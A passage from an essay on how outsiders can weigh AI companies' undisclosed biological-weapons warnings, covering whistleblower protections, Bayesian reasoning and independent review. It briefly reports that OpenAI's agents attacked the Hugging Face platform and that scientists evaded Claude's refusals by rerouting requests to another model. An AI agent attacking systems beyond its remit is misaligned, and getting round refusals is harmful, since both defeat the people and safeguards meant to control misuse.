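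AI employees can speak more easily than Soviet scientists could because they can resign without fleeing their country. A reporter can usually confirm where they work, which American agencies failed to do for Curveball. More of them can come forward, too. But the two dozen sources in the Axios story provide less independent evidence if many of them heard about the same tests in the same meetings. Employees of different companies who describe their own models are closer to being independent. Readers also have to trust Axios about who the sources are. Nobody has questioned these employees as the British questioned Pasechnik, for years and in detail. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants the public to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

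AI companies still have power over their researchers as employers. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three said they feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely.

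OpenAI replied that it had not fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company has not published the evidence, so its own claim rests on secret evidence and remains unresolved. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator.

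California forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or their company's compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Those recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators. The Illinois protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have no protection.

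Google DeepMind's British contracts barred some researchers for life from criticizing the company. Google told staff in October that it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, but it has not changed existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a legally protected disclosure. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared that it would silence colleagues anyway.

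## How should an undisclosed AI-bioweapons warning be judged?

Employees may stay silent, and Illinois's auditors will not start work until 2028, so for now most people have to judge a company's warning by what the company publishes. The weapons cases suggest five questions a reader can ask without seeing the secret evidence.

1. What exactly is the company claiming? A useful answer names the model, the kind of user, the task and what that user could have done without the model. "Cannot rule out" and "can" are different claims, and headlines often merge them.
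2. Who saw the evidence? In most of the vindicated weapons cases, the best source had seen, done or recorded what officials alleged. In a company, that means the staff who ran the tests or read the conversations.
3. Who outside the company saw it? An outsider who runs a separate test adds independent evidence. An outsider who only reads the company's account adds very little.
4. What would refute it? The claim about Kumchang-ri named a place that visitors could walk through. A company can name a test result that would make it withdraw its warning.
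5. Who gains? This is the weakest question, because convenient claims have often been true. It helps most when the answer is surprising, as when a warning makes the company's own product harder to sell.

### What a company's word is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would give dangerous help. Suppose also that its developer would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 harmless, so the developer would warn about 18 dangerous ones and 48 harmless ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger only to 27 percent (18 in 66).

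A more selective developer also warns about 90 percent of dangerous models, but only about 10 percent of harmless ones. It issues 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so its warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 69 percent (18 in 26). The difference between the two developers comes entirely from false alarms, so when judging a warning, it helps to know how often the company has tested a model and found nothing to warn about.

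The absence of a warning can also be evidence. If the first developer tests a model and issues no warning, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent (2 in 34). If the selective developer tests it and issues no warning, the chance falls to about 3 percent (2 in 74). A company that never tests for the danger would be silent either way, so its silence leaves the chance at 20 percent.

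An outside reviewer's support adds little unless the reviewer does something the company has not already done. Suppose a reviewer tests the models independently and would back 80 percent of the first developer's correct warnings and 30 percent of its false ones. Support from this reviewer raises the chance of danger from 27 percent to 50 percent. A reviewer who only reads the company's report might back 90 percent of the correct warnings and 80 percent of the false ones, because a false warning can also read well. Support from that reviewer raises the chance only to 30 percent. All these rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

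### Three warnings side by side

The table applies the five questions to Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its statement about Claude Mythos 5, and its report on users who misused Claude.

| Test | May 2025, Opus 4 | June 2026, Mythos 5 | September 2026, misuse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is specific | Met | Unmet: names the users but not the task | Met |
| The source saw the evidence directly | Met: ran the tests | Met: ran the tests | Met for the conversations, unmet for the laboratories |
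| An independent outsider checked it | Unknown, beyond Deloitte's grading and one expert's questioning | Unknown | Unknown: officials received findings, perhaps not conversations |
| Outsiders could refute it | Met: a large enough laboratory trial would do | Unmet: no public trial covers skilled users | Unmet: the company withheld the names |
| The warning costs the company more than it gains | Met: filters on a new product | Unknown: filters, but also publicity for its best model | Unknown: bans cost little, but the report admits failures |

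Anthropic called its May 2025 decision "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg) and said it could not clearly rule out the danger. Taken literally, that claim holds up, because Ho and Berg reached the same view from the published tests. But it is weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, because the company's policy required safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic therefore resembles the developer that issues warnings for 60 percent of harmless models. Its warning raises a 20 percent chance of danger to about 27 percent.

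Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial then lowers the figure to about 14 percent, assuming a dangerous model would double a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks and a harmless one would make no difference. The trial also found signs of a small benefit on other measures, which raises the figure slightly. Adding the filters was reasonable in May 2025, and it now seems that models of that generation probably did not help novices that much in the laboratory.

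The June 2026 claim, that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced groups, is firmer but harder to interpret. Anthropic also placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons in its *System Card* (2026), but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Both statements can be true if the model helps a capable team with known agents, or with some of the steps towards a new one. Anthropic's summary does not make clear which it meant. In its launch post for Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, Anthropic wrote more cautiously of "a substantial risk of uplift".

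In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. The Iraq claims also grew firmer within months, which was a reason for doubt, but here a more capable model can explain the change. The February conclusion also shows that Anthropic does not issue this warning about every model. If it would do so for 30 percent of harmless models, the June statement raises the chance that the warning is true from 20 to 43 percent.

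It is unclear how much of the biological evidence anyone outside the company examined. The system card has separate sections on outside testing of the model's cyber abilities, behavior and ability to do AI research, but its biology chapter has no such section. A later correction credits the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with contributing to a virology test, but that test concerned known weapons, so it does little to support the claim about well-resourced groups.

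The September 2026 report describes events that Anthropic could see in its own records. Its central claim is only that scientists linked to state institutions used Claude for research with possible military applications and evaded the company's controls. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company had blocked "bad actors", though Anthropic had not accused the scientists of meaning harm. "Blocked" was also too strong, because the filters stopped the grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, but the venom and toxin projects went ahead "largely unimpeded". Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform that had carried the chikungunya request, but the platform's operator was back within days.

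*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is largely true for the public, but others could check some of the claims. The platform behind the chikungunya request had a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them, and Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies and government authorities. If the competitor found the same scientists' requests in its own records, that would independently corroborate Anthropic's account.

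Those companies and officials could easily have exposed an invented case, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it is reasonable to accept that scientists used Claude as the company described. It remains unresolved whether any of the work served a weapons program. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

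### Checking without publishing the hazard

A company can let a reviewer read what it withholds from the public. The OPCW did this with its Salisbury report. It published only a summary, but even Russia, the accused state, could examine the full text.

Anthropic's February report has a heading for an appendix that the company withheld entirely, so readers can't tell whether the missing text matters. A reviewer with the full text could tell them whether it changes the company's ratings and whether the company needed to withhold it. Those ratings were "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and low, with "substantial uncertainty", for novel ones.

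Government testers can run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities and its behavior, so a way to give officials access already exists. Ho and Berg report that the institute had assessed five models from major developers in May 2024, but they caution that outside testers often cannot get the newest models before release and that some have not named the models they tested. Reid reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the British government is giving the institute another £120 million (the article prints euros). If the institute ran biological tests on Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic, and if it was as reliable as the independent reviewer in the earlier example, the 43 percent chance would rise to 67 percent.

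American officials also review models, but only when companies agree. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo review for national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Reviewers should also publish their verdict, even if it is one paragraph long, and list what the company refused to show them.

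Because Hong and colleagues had announced their trial's design in advance, they could not quietly replace their disappointing main measure with the cell-growing task, on which the AI group did better. A developer could make a similar commitment without publishing its grading guide. Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A reviewer who later received the file could confirm that the developer had not rewritten the guide after seeing the scores.

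Companies can also share more with some people than with others. After its chikungunya investigation ended in May 2026, Anthropic shared its findings with governments and the affected companies. It gave the public a summary in September but has not published the conversations. A group of vetted scientists who could read the conversations, but not copy them, would be well placed to judge how much Claude had helped. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI already vets outsiders for a $50,000 bounty program in which they try to break its biology safeguards.

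In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The companies' share consists of computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has yet to announce.

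According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. But it will first work on detecting threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, neither of which involves checking companies' claims. The lab could check those claims later, because its staff will know both biology and the latest models. It would then be judging companies that supply up to two-thirds of its resources and could withdraw the models its research relies on. The AI Security Institute also needs the companies' cooperation, but the government funds it.

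### What reviewers can miss

Reviewers who see the evidence can still misjudge it. Matthew Meselson read the CIA's file on Sverdlovsk but doubted for years that the leak had happened. Analysts with full access to Curveball's reports wrongly believed that the laboratories he described existed.

According to Volz, Anthropic let two former officials read its September report before publication. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI models. Both went further than the company, which had said it did not know what the research was for.

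Weber has rare experience as one of the American officials who dealt with the Soviet germ weapons plant at Stepnogorsk. He knows that a civilian institute can hide a weapons program, but this may also make him quicker to see one in ambiguous evidence. Volz mentions only that he and Monarez reviewed the report. If they did not also read the conversations, their agreement adds little to Anthropic's own word.

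Surveys of experts have a similar weakness. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security specialists in which 70 percent thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Most of the specialists have probably not seen any company's unpublished tests, so their answers may partly reflect the public warnings that a reader is trying to judge.

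Few people know both biology and AI well enough to review these claims, and some of them move between the companies and the bodies that study or oversee them. Calvin Zhang, whose study found large gains for novices on computer tasks, has worked at OpenAI since June. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the British lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI. These moves are legitimate, but reviewers who may later want a job at a company have a reason to go easy on it. The Belfer Center proposes that governments license technical auditors to enforce biological safeguards. An auditor who could lose a license would have a reason to be strict, but if companies could choose their auditors, the lenient ones might get most of the work.

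### Acting before proof

Someone who thinks a warning is probably false can still support acting on it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, proposes a way to turn test results into estimates of overall risk, using historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. A simpler calculation, again with invented figures, shows why a modest probability can be enough to justify acting.

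Suppose a dangerous model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $5 trillion of harm, for an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Filters that prevent half of such attacks would save an expected $2.5 billion a year if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. If the filters cost honest users $500 million a year, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20 percent. If that chance is 27 percent after a developer's warning, the filters are justified even though nearly three in four such warnings are false.

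More precise filters lower that threshold. Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Hindustan Times reports that an August update cut the number of harmless questions they blocked by about 85 percent. If a similar improvement cut the $500 million cost by 85 percent without letting more attacks through, the filters would be worth having at a 3 percent chance of danger.

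This argument works better for filters than it did for the missile strike on al-Shifa, because a company can loosen a filter within weeks. But a precaution based on "cannot rule out" can continue indefinitely, so the company should set a date for reviewing it and say what evidence would lead it to reverse the decision. Besides reducing sales, a filter may delay a treatment by turning away a vaccine researcher. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow biomedical innovation, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse.

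Mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be useful even if every AI warning turned out to be inflated, because they would also hinder an attacker who had never used an AI model. Suppliers would have to look for dangerous sequences and verify their customers before shipping. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have joined scientists in urging the US government to require these checks, but no such law has passed. Suppliers would bear more of the cost than the AI companies, which makes the companies' support less impressive.
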